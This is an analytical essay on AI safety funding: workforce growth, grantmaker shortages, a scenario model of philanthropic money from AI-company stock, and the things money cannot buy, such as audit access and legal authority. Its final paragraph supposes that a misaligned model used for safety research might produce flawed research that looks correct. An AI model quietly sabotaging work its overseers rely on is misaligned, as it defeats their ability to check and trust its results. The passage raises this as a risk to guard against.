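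A crash in AI spending would raise the body's share of the total without giving it any more money. If it had $10 million, half of what it should have had at the start, it would still miss 12 faults that it could find with another $10 million.

Funders don't know how many faults the next $10 million would reveal, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how many good applications they reject and how long organisations take to fill jobs.

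### Is the field short of money or people?

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and the other 500 worked in areas such as policy and advocacy. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made an informed guess for each organisation. The true total is probably higher, because a reader thought he had missed dozens of organisations and he agreed to add the ones the reader had listed.

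The two estimates imply growth of about 40% a year, though McAleese searched more widely the second time. If the workforce grew by another 40% in 2026, the 13 donors' planned giving would rise from about $515,000 per person to $1.2 million. This comparison is crude because some of these people work for AI companies and some grants cover several years. Still, the donors' planned giving is growing much faster than the workforce appears to be.

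Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a field with more promising projects than people to work on them, and says staff time is the main obstacle to expanding the organisation's own impact. But in August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its grantees evidently had plans for much more money. Commitments don't show whether they can spend it well, and Coefficient Giving says that organisations need time to hire and make plans.

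In May 2026 a manager at Coefficient argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that each new grant-maker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that with one fewer hire this money would usually go unspent for another year. The post was a job advert, so the manager had a reason to stress the shortage, but Coefficient had also extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

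One commenter disagreed, naming five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. If so, Coefficient could spend $50 million without a long search. The manager replied that some organisations were waiting for a review or wanted money from other donors. Others could do some good with more money, but less than Coefficient expects from its other grants. The disagreement was therefore partly about the standard for a grant. The commenter was asking whether more money would do any good, while Coefficient was comparing that with the good it could do elsewhere or later.

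Managers are scarce too. Coefficient has hired successful grant-makers straight from university, but according to the same post it can take on only so many before it needs more experienced people to manage them. Higher pay could attract some of those people from AI companies, but it can't quickly increase the number with ten years' experience in the field, because the field employed very few people ten years ago.

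Small projects seem to lack money. In grantmaking.ai's July 2026 round, reviewers endorsed 91 applications, according to Manifund, but only 33 received money. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding all 91 would have cost less than $3 million. A large donor could easily afford that, but checking hundreds of small applications takes staff time, which large donors say they lack.

### A flood of donations?

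AI safety could soon receive far more money from shares in AI companies. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, models how much of this wealth might reach the field and how much the field could use. The model covers the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. It estimates how much the foundation and the founders could turn into cash, how much of that they would give away, and what fraction of the donations would go to AI safety, narrowly defined.

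In the central scenario, annual funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays almost flat until 2035. The field can use only $0.92 billion of that responsibly in 2028. About $20 billion in unspent funding builds up by 2032, and the field can't use a full year's funding until 2033.

The 2028 jump depends on both sources being able to start selling large amounts of stock that year. If they sell later, the money will arrive later, and if investors lose confidence in AI, both sources could shrink at once. PierreChuzeville calls the model a scenario and not a forecast, and invites people to challenge its assumptions.

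The estimate of how much money the field can use already looks low. In the model, the whole field could use $0.92 billion in 2028, but Coefficient alone expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The model also starts from $220 million of funding in 2025, less than 40% of Manifund's total of $566 million. Part of the gap comes from the model's narrower definition of AI safety, and part from the difference between committing money and using it well. But if the model started from Manifund's total and kept the same growth rate, the field could use about $2.4 billion in 2028, and much less money would be left unused.

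Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* discusses Nan Ransohoff's wider estimate of AI wealth going to all causes. The magazine's editors expect money to arrive faster than anyone can absorb it, and they think the technology industry has a mixed record with windfalls.

Fortune (2026) gives a more optimistic view of large grants. Since 2019 the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott has given more than $26 billion to existing nonprofits in large gifts with no conditions. In a three-year study by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, 90% of recipients reported benefits such as stronger finances, larger programmes and less staff burnout. This is a good reason not to assume that large grants overwhelm their recipients. But the study relied on self-reports, and most charities can recruit from a much larger pool than an organisation looking for alignment researchers.

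If a surge in funding is coming, there is a case for spending more before it arrives. Coefficient Giving is expanding partly so that organisations will be ready for new donors. A grant that trains ten managers in 2026 may achieve little that year but let the field use much more money in 2028. If the surge never comes, some of those organisations will have to shrink, as many did after FTX collapsed.

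### What money can't buy

Doubling a testing body's budget wouldn't let it examine a model that its developer keeps private, because only the developer or a government can grant access. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to make frontier developers give outside auditors access from the start of development. Auditors could then study a model's internal workings and train it further to see whether dangerous abilities appear.

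Money can't provide legal authority either. Russell has complained that there are more regulations on sandwich shops than on AI companies (University of Oxford, 2024). The US centre could spend $100 million on tests and still have no power to stop a release. Bengio and colleagues would require developers to present evidence that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, and would let governments halt development or release if a model showed worrying abilities. A modest testing budget might then achieve more than a large one does today, because developers would have to respond to what the testers found.

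More money could reduce the field's independence, because in PierreChuzeville's model all of it comes from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. The field could have 30 times as much money as in 2025 and still have few groups willing to publish an embarrassing report about OpenAI or Anthropic.

More money can partly make up for a short testing period before a release, since testers with more staff and compute can run more tests at once. But a bigger team won't necessarily find in a few days the kind of dangerous ability that took two months to discover in GPT-4. Even with a long test, testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

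Higher pay would help most where the obstacle is recruitment. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for more compute and for salaries high enough to attract the best people. Government bodies have less freedom to do this, but officials with the legal right to inspect a model still need colleagues who understand it. Bengio and colleagues don't treat legal powers as a substitute for funding. They argue that public institutions will need far more money and talent than current plans provide.

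Safety research may also come to depend less on people and more on chips. Companies already use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and some safety experiments need a lot of compute. If AI could do much of a safety researcher's work, donors could buy research by renting chips, and a shortage of experienced people would matter less. Reserving a fixed share of compute for safety would then be a more sensible target than it is now. But people would still have to check the results, and a misaligned model might produce flawed safety research that looks correct.
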